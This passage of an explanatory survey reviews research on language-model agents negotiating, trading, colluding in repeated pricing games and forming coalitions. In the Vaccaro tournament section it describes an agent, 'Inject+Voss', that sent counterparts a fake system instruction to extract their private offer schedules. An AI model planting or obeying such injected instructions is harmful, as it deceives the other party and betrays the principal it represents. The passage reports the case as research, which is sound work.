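These results also come from old models, the May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Qian and colleagues also tried two smaller models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades.

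### Bargaining over more than price

Newer models also leave gains unclaimed when a contract has several terms. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 negotiation tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. It tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two models with freely downloadable weights. The eight market structures range from one buyer and one seller negotiating over one product to several buyers and sellers negotiating over several products, and six of them have more than two parties.

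Each agent sees the product's pictures and description and its own private preferences. In every round, it writes private notes on what the other side seems to want, then sends a message with a complete contract attached. The two sides reach a deal when they propose identical contracts, and the deal is valid only if neither side loses from it.

Suppose a phone is worth $500 to a buyer and costs the seller $400. Free returns would be worth $40 to the buyer and cost the seller $10, while express delivery would be worth $15 and cost $25. The best contract includes free returns but not express delivery, for a joint surplus of $100 + $30 = $130. If the two haggle over price alone, they realise $100, or 77% of that. If the contract includes both extras, they realise $120, or 92%. The best contract is acceptable to both at any price from $410 to $540.

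The price only divides the surplus, as it did with the chips, but the other terms can increase it. To find terms that do, each side has to work out what the other cares about. Talking can help with this and so increase the surplus, which it can't do when the parties are negotiating only a single number.

Liu and colleagues score each negotiation out of 100, based on whether the agents reach a valid deal, how much joint surplus the deal creates and how quickly they reach it. High-surplus deals get disproportionate weight. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3. The score is not a share of the possible surplus, so it can't be compared with the 62% from the chip game. Agreement rates were high, and Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to agents that failed to uncover hidden preferences or trade one term against another.

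Scores were on average 5.7 points lower in markets with several buyers or sellers than in two-party bargaining, and as much as 11.5 points lower for the open-weight models. Liu and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign of weak strategic reasoning, but part of it could come from which partners the agents choose. In these markets, they measure a deal against the surplus available to the best buyer–seller pair. If the phone is worth $500 to one buyer and $460 to another, and there are no extras to negotiate, a deal with the second buyer creates $60 out of a possible $100, however well the two bargain.

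### Stronger and weaker models in one market

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) tested agents of unequal strength in a market for real goods in December 2025. The agents traded for 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office, each of whom had a $100 budget. Claude, Anthropic's model, first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a channel on Slack, a messaging platform. Nobody could intervene once trading began. In the run whose deals were binding, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

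Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs, including the real one, used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants did not know which run was real or how the runs differed.

The table gives Anthropic's estimates of what a person gained or lost by having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

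| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a 7-point scale | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price estimates compare sales of the same item across runs, which controls for differences in the items Opus and Haiku agents had to sell. The difference of about $2.50 is substantial given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus handled the sale and $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35.

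Anthropic also reports that the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, against $18.63 when both were Opus. The $5.55 gap probably overstates the effect of the weaker buyer, because the two groups of deals covered different items. The like-for-like comparison puts the effect at $2.45. Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in that estimate too. It assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trades, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

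The price differences changed how buyer and seller split the gain from a trade, since the extra money an Opus seller received came from the buyer. The two extra deals are harder to classify because they could be new trades or trades that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made. The four runs produced 782 deals in total. The real run, in which every agent was Opus, had 186, so the other three averaged about 199. If stronger agents had greatly enlarged the market, the real run should have had more deals than that average. One run is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with Opus agents winning deals at the expense of Haiku agents. Anthropic could not calculate the market's efficiency because it did not know what every item was worth to every person.

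### Whether people noticed

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. These averages alone do not establish that each deal seemed fair, because deals rated unfair in opposite directions could also average about 4.

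The survey also asked participants to rank their results from all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. But a survey of 28 people could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus, and both the rankings and the satisfaction scores lean slightly towards Opus. The disadvantage of having Haiku was therefore not obvious to participants, though a larger survey might find that some noticed it.

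People's instructions to their agents had no clear effect. Some people asked their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be pleasant to colleagues. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining did not pay less. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference shrank to around $1 and could easily have been chance.

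This comparison is weaker than the one between models, because people chose their own instructions and Claude decided which ones counted as aggressive. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

Anthropic was also testing its own products on employees who had volunteered and were trading with colleagues. Strangers with more at stake might give different instructions and bargain differently. Since both models were versions of Claude, the size of the gap is weak evidence of how models from different companies would fare against each other. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its stronger model gets better deals, but random assignment makes the price gap more credible than an ordinary vendor's claim. Anthropic also published the results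 that showed no clear effect.

### What agents do not know about their principals

When researchers assign the payoffs, an agent knows exactly what each option is worth to the party it represents. An agent acting for a real person, its principal, has to infer this, so it can negotiate a good price for the wrong item. One participant in Project Deal ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned.

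A swap among three readers shows how to tell this kind of loss from a bargaining loss. Ann brings a cookbook, Ben a thriller and Cara a history book. Each reader values their favourite of these books at 10 points, their second choice at 4 and the one they brought at 0. Ann's favourite is the history book, Ben's is the cookbook and Cara's is the thriller, so the best exchange gives everyone their favourite, for a total of 30 points.

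Now suppose Ann's agent mistakenly ranks the thriller above the history for her, and Ben's agent mistakenly ranks the history above the cookbook for him. Under these rankings, the best exchange gives Ann the thriller, Ben the history and Cara the cookbook, for an apparent 24 points. If the agents agree on it, they have bargained perfectly given their information, but all three people get their second choice, worth 12 points in total. The 18-point loss comes entirely from the agents' errors about what Ann and Ben prefer.

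In this case, the real total would have been higher if the agents had been worse at trading. If Ann and Ben had been the only ones to swap, the agents would have counted 14 points instead of 24, but the real total would have been 14 instead of 12.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) looked for this difference in a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and exchanged the books on an open trading floor. Each person also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared that ranking with the one their agent had inferred. On average, the two rankings put 61% of pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but a person could still easily end up with a book they like less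 than another that was available.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their principals. In the chip game, the agents knew their own values exactly, so the language models missed 38% or more of the possible gain because of how they traded and what they did not know about one another. The two results are compatible because the Claude agents were newer and swapping whole books takes less calculation than trading chips, where both colours and quantities can vary. A stronger model might reduce the losses in the chip game, but an agent that misunderstands its principal may need a longer interview or permission to check back before closing a deal.

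Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again made more difference than the instructions. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, from the French technology site Clubic, reports that there were 201 participants and that half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to help everyone leave with a book. The instructions did change the agents' behaviour, as the more cooperative ones accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. But by Clubic's figures, the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher, while agents running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those running on Haiku.

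These scores are based on Claude's ranking of the books, not the person's own, so they measure how well an agent obtained what it believed the person wanted. Because those beliefs were often wrong, the person may have benefited less than the 0.12-point advantage suggests.

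## Do language models settle on cooperative or competitive play?

Language models can settle on cooperative or competitive play, and the same model may do both under different instructions. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that agents reached the competitive outcome when their prompt told them to maximise their profit from the current round. Agents built on the same model reached the cooperative outcome when the prompt described a ten-round game and explained what everyone would gain from restraint. It is harder to establish why an agent cooperates, because a trained habit of agreeing, a concern for fairness and a calculation of long-run profit can all lead to the same move.

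### Two firms choosing how much to produce

Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Each firm chooses its output without knowing the other's choice. Economists call this a Cournot game. The table shows what a firm earns from three levels of output.

| Firm's own output | Rival makes 3 | Rival makes 4 | Rival makes 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
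| 3 | 18 | 15 | 13.50 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| 4.5 | 20.25 | 15.75 | 13.50 |

If the rival makes r units, a firm's most profitable output is (12 − r)/2. When the rival makes 4, the firm also does best by making 4, so the Nash equilibrium is for both firms to make 4. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16. Their joint profit is highest when they make 6 units in total. If each makes 3, the price is 6 and each earns 18. But a firm that expects its rival to make 3 does best by making 4.5, which earns it 20.25 and leaves the rival with 13.50.

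The two firms face the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma, but each can vary its output continuously, so an experimenter can see how far the agents have moved it from 4 towards 3. "Cooperation" here means only cooperation between the firms. Their customers pay 6 instead of 4, which is why competition authorities call this collusion.

### One model under several prompts

Yao and colleagues ran the quantity game and a bidding game with agents built on Google's Gemini Pro. Each agent ran in its own session and could not send messages or see another agent's reasoning. In every round, a program collected the agents' choices, calculated the results and reported them back.

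In the bidding game, agents compete for shares of a fixed resource, such as network capacity. An agent's share is its bid divided by the total of all bids, and it pays its bid in full. Suppose the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents. In the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5, receives half the resource, worth 1, and ends up with 0.5 after paying its bid. If both cut their bids to 0.1, they still receive half each but end up with 0.9.

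The agents' behaviour depended heavily on the prompt. Agents told to consider only the current round converged on the Nash equilibrium. Those told to maximise their total over several rounds recognised that the game was repeated but changed their choices very slowly, and the result depended on their random first moves. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, play was unstable.

Another prompt for the bidding game contained much more guidance. It described a ten-round game and explained that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, they would keep their shares and pay less. It also included advice to signal cooperation with a low bid, match a rival's low bids and punish exploitation. Over three successive trials with two agents, play approached the Pareto frontier and settled on the outcome with the highest total payoff.

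In one round, an agent bid 0.1 while its rival bid 0.2. The agent received a third of the resource and earned 0.57. It could have earned about 0.94 against the same rival by bidding 0.43. The agent wrote that 0.57 was still better than the 0.5 it had earned at the start, and that the rival might lower its own bid to 0.1 after seeing the agent's. It bid 0.1 again in the next round.

Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to cooperate when they have several rounds and know that the game is not zero-sum. In the bidding experiment, the prompt supplied both the goal and a strategy for reaching it, so the result shows only that the model can carry out a plan of mutual restraint without exchanging messages. The prompt that mentioned only cumulative profit is a better test of what the model does without such guidance, and it did not reliably produce cooperation. The researchers say that other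 models behave similarly, but they present results only for Gemini.

### Why the length of the game matters

Repetition can make restraint profitable even for a selfish agent. In the quantity game above, a firm that cheats on a cooperating rival earns 20.25 instead of 18 in that round, a gain of 2.25. If the rival responds by making 4 units from then on, the cheating firm earns 16 in every later round, 2 less than if both had kept cooperating. The threat of this response is enough to deter cheating if each round has at least a 53% chance of being followed by another.

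A known final round undermines the threat. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so two selfish firms would both make 4. Since nothing they do earlier can change that, they also have no reason for restraint in the round before, and the same is true of every earlier round. This reasoning, called backward induction, implies that two fully rational firms, each certain that the other is rational and selfish, would never cooperate in a ten-round game.

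Yao and colleagues' agents cooperated for part of the game. In their version of the quantity game, the price started from 15 instead of 12, so the Nash output was 5 per firm and the joint optimum was 3.75. Both agents began at 5. One cut its output to 4 and then to 3.75, and the other followed after seeing the first cut. By round five, both were making 3.75. Near the end, in round nine, an agent raised its output to 4.5. In the final round, an agent made 5.25, the most profitable response to a rival at 4.5.

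The late defection suggests strategic calculation, because a merely agreeable agent would have had no reason to stop cooperating just as the game was ending. Backward induction alone, however, would have ruled out the early cooperation too. Uncertainty about the rival could explain both the early cooperation and the late defection. A firm that expects its rival to match its restraint for most of the game can earn the cooperative profit for several rounds and then defect near the end.

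### Whether the agents care about fairness

Yao and colleagues also read the agents' written reasoning, found frequent appeals to fairness, and fitted a formula to their choices. In the formula, an agent acts as if it were maximising

own profit + θ × (others' estimated profits) − (γ/2) × (sum of squared differences in output).

The weight θ measures concern for the other agents' profits, and γ measures the desire to keep outputs equal. An agent doesn't know its rivals' payoffs, so it assumes they resemble its own. If both weights are 0, agents play the Nash equilibrium. If θ is 1, two identical firms choose the joint optimum.

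With two firms and γ at 0, the formula gives a simple way to infer θ from what the agents do:

θ = (15 − 2 × own output − rival's output) ÷ rival's output.

θ is 0 when both agents make 5 and 1 when both make 3.75. An agent that cuts its output to 4 while its rival stays at 5 has a θ of (15 − 8 − 5)/5 = 0.4.

Yao and colleagues then tested how an agent would respond to betrayal. They set the rival's output to 5.625, the most profitable output for cheating on an agent that produces 3.75, and the agent raised its own output to 5. When they cut the rival's output to 2.5 in the next round, the agent returned to 3.75. They describe this as retaliation and forgiveness, with θ falling to 0 and γ rising to 1 after the betrayal.

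However, one observed output cannot determine two unknown weights. A θ of 0.1 and a γ of 1.9 would fit the agent's choice of 5 equally well. Because 5 is also the Nash output, a simpler explanation is that the agent followed the rule "cooperate until the rival cheats, then go back to the equilibrium," which requires no concern for equality.

The researchers also wrote an equation for how θ changes over time, based on whether agents can see one another's individual choices, the fraction of rounds remaining, and how far the rival has exceeded the cooperative output. In a ten-round game, the equation limits θ to 0.6 in round five and 0.2 in round nine, but the agents' actual outputs implied values of 1.0 and 0.6. The equation correctly predicts that θ falls near the end of the game, but its limits are too low.

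Identical firms make fairness hard to test, because equal outputs are also the most profitable outcome for the pair. Yao and colleagues therefore varied how much the market was worth to each firm. The agents still chose similar outputs when the difference was small, but switched abruptly to outputs that maximised their own immediate profit when it was large. The researchers interpret this as a limit on how much an agent will give up for equality.

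We would expect self-interested firms to make a similar switch. Consider again the game in which the price is 12 minus total output, but with a production cost of 0.50 per unit for one firm and none for the other. The lower-cost firm earns 17.36 in the Nash equilibrium. It would earn 17.99 if both firms made 2.94 units, the equal output with the highest joint profit, so it has a selfish reason to accept equal output. If the other firm's cost is 3 per unit, the lower-cost firm earns 25 in the Nash equilibrium but only 17.72 from the best equal output, so it should refuse. Joint profit would be highest if the lower-cost firm made everything, but then the other firm would earn nothing unless it received a side payment.

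Groups of more than two agents cooperated when they could see every agent's choice but behaved erratically when they could see only the total. A firm needs only the total to calculate its profit, so Yao and colleagues take the difference as evidence that a notion of fairness is built into the agents. But a selfish agent may also want the individual figures, so that it can reward restraint and punish cheating. If three rivals make 9 units between them, the total does not show whether each made 3 or one made far more than the others.

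### When cooperative agents meet harder bargainers

Copies of one model may cooperate with each other but still do badly against a different opponent. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues study this in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* using an empirical meta-game. They treat each model as a strategy someone could choose for a negotiation, then ask which choices would be stable.

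The method starts with cross-play, in which different models negotiate against one another. Researchers run many games for each pairing and record the average payoffs in a table. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, which may be a mixture of models. Suppose there are only two models, a hard bargainer and a soft one, with these average payoffs.

| Pairing | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Hard against hard | 0 each |
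| Hard against soft | 6 for hard, 3 for soft |
| Soft against soft | 5 each |

If a fraction p of opponents are hard, a hard bargainer expects to earn 6 × (1 − p), since it earns nothing against another hard bargainer. A soft bargainer expects to earn 3p + 5 × (1 − p), or 5 − 2p. These expected payoffs are equal, at 4.5, when p is one-quarter. If every agent were soft, each would earn 5, but this is not an equilibrium because any one of them could earn 6 by switching to hard bargaining.

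The payoffs are estimated from a limited number of games, so both they and the equilibrium calculated from them are uncertain. If the true payoff to hard against soft were 5.5 instead of 6, the equilibrium share of hard bargainers would be 14%. If it were 6.5, the share would be 33%. Smithline and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw games at random from the ones they recorded, allowing repeats, and recalculate the results each time to see how much they vary.

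Smithline and colleagues applied the method to dividing items that the parties valued differently. They tested nine language-model variants, along with agents trained by reinforcement learning and agents that followed simple rules. They evaluated the agents at equilibrium on regret (what a player loses by using a given strategy instead of the best available one), welfare (the parties' combined payoff) and envy-freeness (whether no party would prefer another's share to its own).

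OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o gave the best balance of welfare and fairness and were also the least exploitable. Individual success and group welfare therefore conflicted less than in the hard-and-soft example, where the agents that raise the total also lose to hard bargainers. A rigid strategy named Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. More strategic guidance in the prompt reduced blatant mistakes, so some of the exploitable behaviour came from a lack of skill rather than generosity. The ranking is out of date, since GPT-4o came out in 2024 and o3-mini in early 2025.

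### Warm and ruthless negotiators

Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger tournament to test whether agents do better by being nice. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents, then ran 180,098 two-party negotiations between them. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a rental contract and the terms of a job.

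Vaccaro and colleagues found that, across all negotiations, warmer agents earned more points than colder ones and their counterparts were more satisfied. Their advantage came from avoiding impasses. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more. Suppose a cold agent averages 70 points per deal but reaches a deal only half the time, while a warm agent averages 50 points and reaches a deal 90% of the time. If an impasse earns nothing, the cold agent averages 35 points per negotiation and the warm agent 45.

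A press release from MIT Sloan (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value for itself. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well at reaching agreements, creating value and claiming it. Warmth in this tournament was therefore partly a bargaining technique and not necessarily a sign of generosity.

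The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each of its nearly 400 negotiations by working through its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the prompt that earned the most points in the multi-issue scenarios also used this kind of step-by-step reasoning. The agent using that prompt ranked in the 99th percentile for creating joint value, and only one other agent had more satisfied counterparts. When there were several issues to trade, careful calculation was compatible with a good outcome for the other side.

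"Inject+Voss" sent its counterparts what looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from first to final and promising that it would not see the answers. It used the answers to reject anything worse than what the counterpart was prepared to give. The agent was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. The overall rankings counted satisfaction as well as points, so they rewarded warmth more than a points-only contest would have.

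The tournament's results do not isolate the effect of warmth, because participants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. The evidence from the agents' language is weaker still. Vaccaro and colleagues found that gratitude and positive language were associated with agreement, and long conversations with impasses. But agents may express gratitude because they have reached a deal, and a negotiation may run long because the parties are stuck.

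Whether hard or soft bargaining earns more also depends on the mix of opponents. In the hard-and-soft example, hard bargainers earn 3 and soft ones 4 when half the opponents are hard. When only a tenth are hard, hard bargainers earn 5.4 and soft ones 4.8. A round-robin tournament can therefore reward softness because many of its entrants are aggressive. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports that many participants did assume a ruthless agent would do best. Jared Curhan, one of the study's co-authors, cautions in the same article that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are too poor for it to walk away. Agents in the tournament also met only once in each negotiation, so they had no history to reward or punish.

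### Unfamiliar partners and settings

An agent that cooperates well in a game its designer knows can fail in an unfamiliar one. The Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, tested for this by putting agents in situations their designers had not seen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the results from 25 teams. Every agent used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and organise the model's reasoning.

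The agents played in five kinds of simulated setting. In one, workers decided whether to strike for higher wages, knowing a strike would succeed only if enough of them joined. In the others, merchants haggled over prices, friends chose a pub, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Sometimes copies of the submitted agent formed the majority, which tested whether they could keep cooperating with each other. At other times, one copy joined a group of unfamiliar agents and had to adapt to their behaviour.

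Scores ran from 0 for the lowest possible result in a scenario to 1 for the highest. The average was 0.426, although agents came close to 0.9 in one scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent, and the others did about as well or worse. Smith and colleagues found the biggest weaknesses in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

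Those estimates are hard to interpret as measures of separate skills. The organisers listed persuasion as a requirement in every setting except haggling, and coordination only in the pub setting. A low score for "coordination" may therefore reflect some other difficulty of choosing a pub. Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher in the scenarios available during development, which suggests that the teams had tailored them to those scenarios.

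The contest nevertheless shows that poor cooperation can come from poor execution. Agents lost track of their task, made selfish choices and did not always follow the strategy in their own code. However, the contest used a small model from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Agreeableness, prompts and calculation

Developers train chatbots to be helpful and polite, which could make their agents too willing to concede. The chip-trading results of Qian and colleagues fit this explanation, since GPT-4o made cautious offers that left the other side a large gain. But these offers could also be a calculated attempt to avoid rejection. Ali's experiment with three representatives is harder to explain by agreeableness, because the proposer often put forward plans that harmed another group and led to a veto.

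In *LLM Rationalis?*, the models' bargaining looks more like a fixed routine than either agreeableness or strategic calculation. The paper compares two-party bargaining by people and by four leading models. People adjusted smoothly to the situation and to what they inferred about the other side. The models tended to anchor at one extreme of the range in which a deal was possible, whether their bargaining position was strong or weak. An agreeable negotiator would not open at an extreme in its own favour, and a calculating one would take the strength of its position into account.

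Prompts can override a model's trained tendencies, as the two outcomes in Yao and colleagues' bidding game show. *Agentic markets* warns that the performance of language-model agents depends strongly on prompts, implementation and the structure of the environment. But in Anthropic's book exchange, how well agents did depended more on the choice of model than on instructions to be ruthless or cooperative. Yao and colleagues' prompts changed the objective and explained a strategy, whereas telling an agent to be ruthless may not help it much to find a better trade.

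*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) argues from its negotiation experiments that greater general capability does not guarantee rational or fair bargaining, contrary to the expectation that more capable models calculate better and so play closer to equilibrium. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* tested more than 30 models in over 5,000 games with up to ten agents, covering item allocation, treaty bargaining and the division of a public budget. More capable models made the group more efficient, but they also took more of the surplus from weaker agents. Play changed from fair to exploitative within the range of current frontier models. Gaps in capability had less effect in treaty bargaining than in the other two games, so the rules of a negotiation can limit how much a stronger agent takes.

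## Which coalitions do language models form, and do they hold?

In a group of three or more, an agent has to choose its partners as well as its terms. Language models will form groups when asked, but there is little evidence that these groups serve their members' interests, and even less on how models choose partners when they need votes to win. Researchers have mostly studied easier questions, such as whether agents say they want to change groups and whether simulated political parties write an agreement that resembles the real one.

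### Partitions and Nash stability

A partition puts each agent in exactly one group, which may contain only that agent. It is Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another existing group or be alone, assuming all others stay where they are.

Suppose agents A, B and C can work separately or together, and earn the following amounts.

| Partition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
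| A with B, C alone | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| A with C, B alone | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B with C, A alone | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| All together | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If A and B work together, C earns 2 alone but could earn 4 by joining them, so this partition is unstable. If all three work together, each earns 4 and would earn only 2 by leaving. This is the only Nash-stable partition of the five.

Yet A and B would both earn more without C. Nash stability doesn't account for this because it considers only one agent's move at a time and lets C join without A and B's consent. Under individual stability, an agent can join a group only if no current member loses, so A and B could keep C out and their pair would be stable. Core stability requires that no set of agents could all gain by leaving together, so the group of three is not core stable. Negotiators can usually refuse a partner or leave with an ally, so Nash stability alone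 is a poor predictor of whether a negotiated coalition will last.

Some games have no Nash-stable partition. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives an example in which a strong agent earns 0.85 alone, a weak one earns 0.25 alone, and each earns 0.32 if they work together. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, which then gains by leaving, so neither arrangement is stable.

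### Asking models which group they prefer

Guo and colleagues put six agents through 2,400 episodes of coalition formation. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each episode, the agents formed groups to answer a question that could call for mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. The researchers scored every agent on these three skills and defined a group's value as

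value = average of the group's best score in each skill − 0.15 × (number of members)^1.3.

The second term is the cost of coordination, and members share the value equally.

In each round, an agent saw the current groups and the question, compared its own group with another, and stated which it preferred. Only one agent could move per round. An episode ended when no agent preferred to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers then asked every agent to compare its group with every other group and with standing alone. They repeated each comparison three times and took the majority answer. If no agent preferred an alternative to its own group, they counted the partition as stable.

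This procedure tests how models choose a group, but it involves no bargaining. Shares were fixed, no group could turn a newcomer away, and the agents could not make each other offers.

The table compares six ways of forming the groups, with 400 episodes for each.

| Method | Stable partitions | Same preference when asked again | Accuracy of groups' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – | 58% |
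| Greedy rule (join the group with the highest immediate share) | 52.1% | 71% | 69% |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 64% | 72% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% | 75% |
| Majority vote over several chains of reasoning | 62.7% | 79% | 77% |
| Structured prompt | 73.2% | 86% | 81% |

The structured prompt instructed an agent to list the members' skills, look for complementary or redundant ones, estimate how well each group would perform, consider the cost of coordination, and then choose by its own expected share. Leaving out the step on complementary skills lowered stability the most, by 7.8 percentage points. Guo and colleagues conclude that the prompt's game-theoretic content improved the results more than step-by-step reasoning alone would have. But the prompt also named the quantities in the researchers' payoff formula, so it may have helped mainly because the agents learned from it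 what to maximise.

Stability also depended on the group's models and size. With the structured prompt, the stability rate was 81.2% when all the agents ran on Claude, 78.5% when they all ran on GPT-4 and 62.3% when they all ran on Llama. The mixed teams were less stable than the Claude or GPT-4 teams but gave more accurate answers than any single-model team. The stability rate fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

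### Were the stable groups really stable?

These results count a grouping as stable if the models' responses indicated no preference for moving. By the researchers' own formula, however, any agent in a group would have done better alone. With the published skill scores, each of the six agents gets between 0.51 and 0.57 working alone, while members of the best possible pair get 0.19 each and members of larger groups get less. Everyone working alone is therefore the only Nash-stable partition, yet the groups in the experiment had 2.1 members on average.

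One episode that Guo and colleagues present as a success illustrates the problem. A GPT-4 agent working alone joined a pair, giving as its reason that its strength in mathematics complemented the pair's factual knowledge. Under the formula, joining cut the agent's payoff from 0.57 to 0.04. The agent may have prioritised answering the question correctly over maximising this payoff, in which case joining could have been sensible. But then the formula does not describe the agents' goals, and theorems based on it do not explain their behaviour.

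The experiments also do not satisfy the theorems' main assumption. One theorem guarantees that agents can find a stable partition if they can reliably tell which of two groups would give them a higher payoff. This requires a model's margin of error to be less than half the smallest difference in payoffs. Guo and colleagues put that difference at about 0.08, so the error must be below about 0.04, but they measured errors of 0.14 to 0.22. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover these models. The smallest difference is actually much less than 0.08, because one GPT-4 agent's payoffs from pairing with each of the two Claude agents differ by only 0.005.

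Another theorem drops the requirement of accuracy and relies on consistency instead. It gives a minimum probability of reaching a stable partition, which Guo and colleagues calculate as

0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35.

Here a model repeats its answer 86% of the time on five difficult comparisons and 98% of the time on ten easy ones. The 0.90 is the chance that consistent agents reach a stable partition. The calculation treats all the answers as independent and takes the 0.90 from the same experiment, so the observed 73.2% does not independently confirm the theorem. Replacing 0.90 with the theorem's minimum of 0.38 lowers the bound to about 15%, which even random groups exceed.

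The results show stability rising with consistency, but this is partly because the final stability check uses the same kind of question as the consistency measure. A model that always answered "stay" would be perfectly consistent and would make every partition stable, however bad its group was. Guo and colleagues leave tests on newer models to future work.

### Simulating party coalitions

Talks between political parties offer a different test because the simulated agreement can be compared with a real one. *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (Moghimifar, Li and colleagues, 2024) simulated coalition talks in Austria, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal, using governments formed between 2011 and 2013. Each simulation had only two parties, and the researchers chose pairs that had governed together, so the study could not show which parties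 would team up.

The agents negotiated over individual statements from the parties' manifestos, with up to three rounds per statement. An agent could support a statement, oppose it, propose a new wording, or drop its opposition to one of the other party's statements to win a concession. The researchers then compared the result with the real coalition agreement, using GPT-4 to label each statement as included, partly included or not included.

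They scored the predictions by macro F1, which measures how well a method identifies each label and gives the three labels equal weight. Always guessing the most common label would score 23 out of 100 on the German Christian Democrats' manifesto. With GPT-3.5, the negotiating agents averaged 46.5 across the twelve manifestos. But a single call to the same model, judging each statement without negotiation, averaged 45.7.

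Even that small advantage may not come from bargaining. The negotiating agents used feedback on how closely their results matched the real agreement to update their strategies. When Moghimifar and colleagues removed this learning, the agents' average fell to 44.9, below that of the model that did not negotiate.

Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, simulated talks among the three parties that formed the Flemish government after Belgium's 2019 elections: the N-VA, CD&V and Open Vld. The researchers again fixed the membership in advance. They trained a separate version of Google's Gemma 3 27B on each party's manifesto, partly because the base model tended to give neutral answers, and let each agent look up passages from its manifesto during the talks. A formateur, the negotiator responsible for assembling a government, drafted an agreement over four rounds on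 each of 22 policy topics taken from the real agreement.

Another model, Qwen3.6 27B, then compared the simulated provisions with the real ones. Across three runs, it classified 9.9% as present in the real agreement, 35.9% as partly present and 54.2% as absent. Education had the highest share present, at 23.2%, while finance had only 1.1%. Many of the absent provisions contained invented details, such as a target of spending 1.15% of national product on education. Some contradicted the real policy. One would have made a means test for social housing voluntary, whereas the real agreement made it compulsory.

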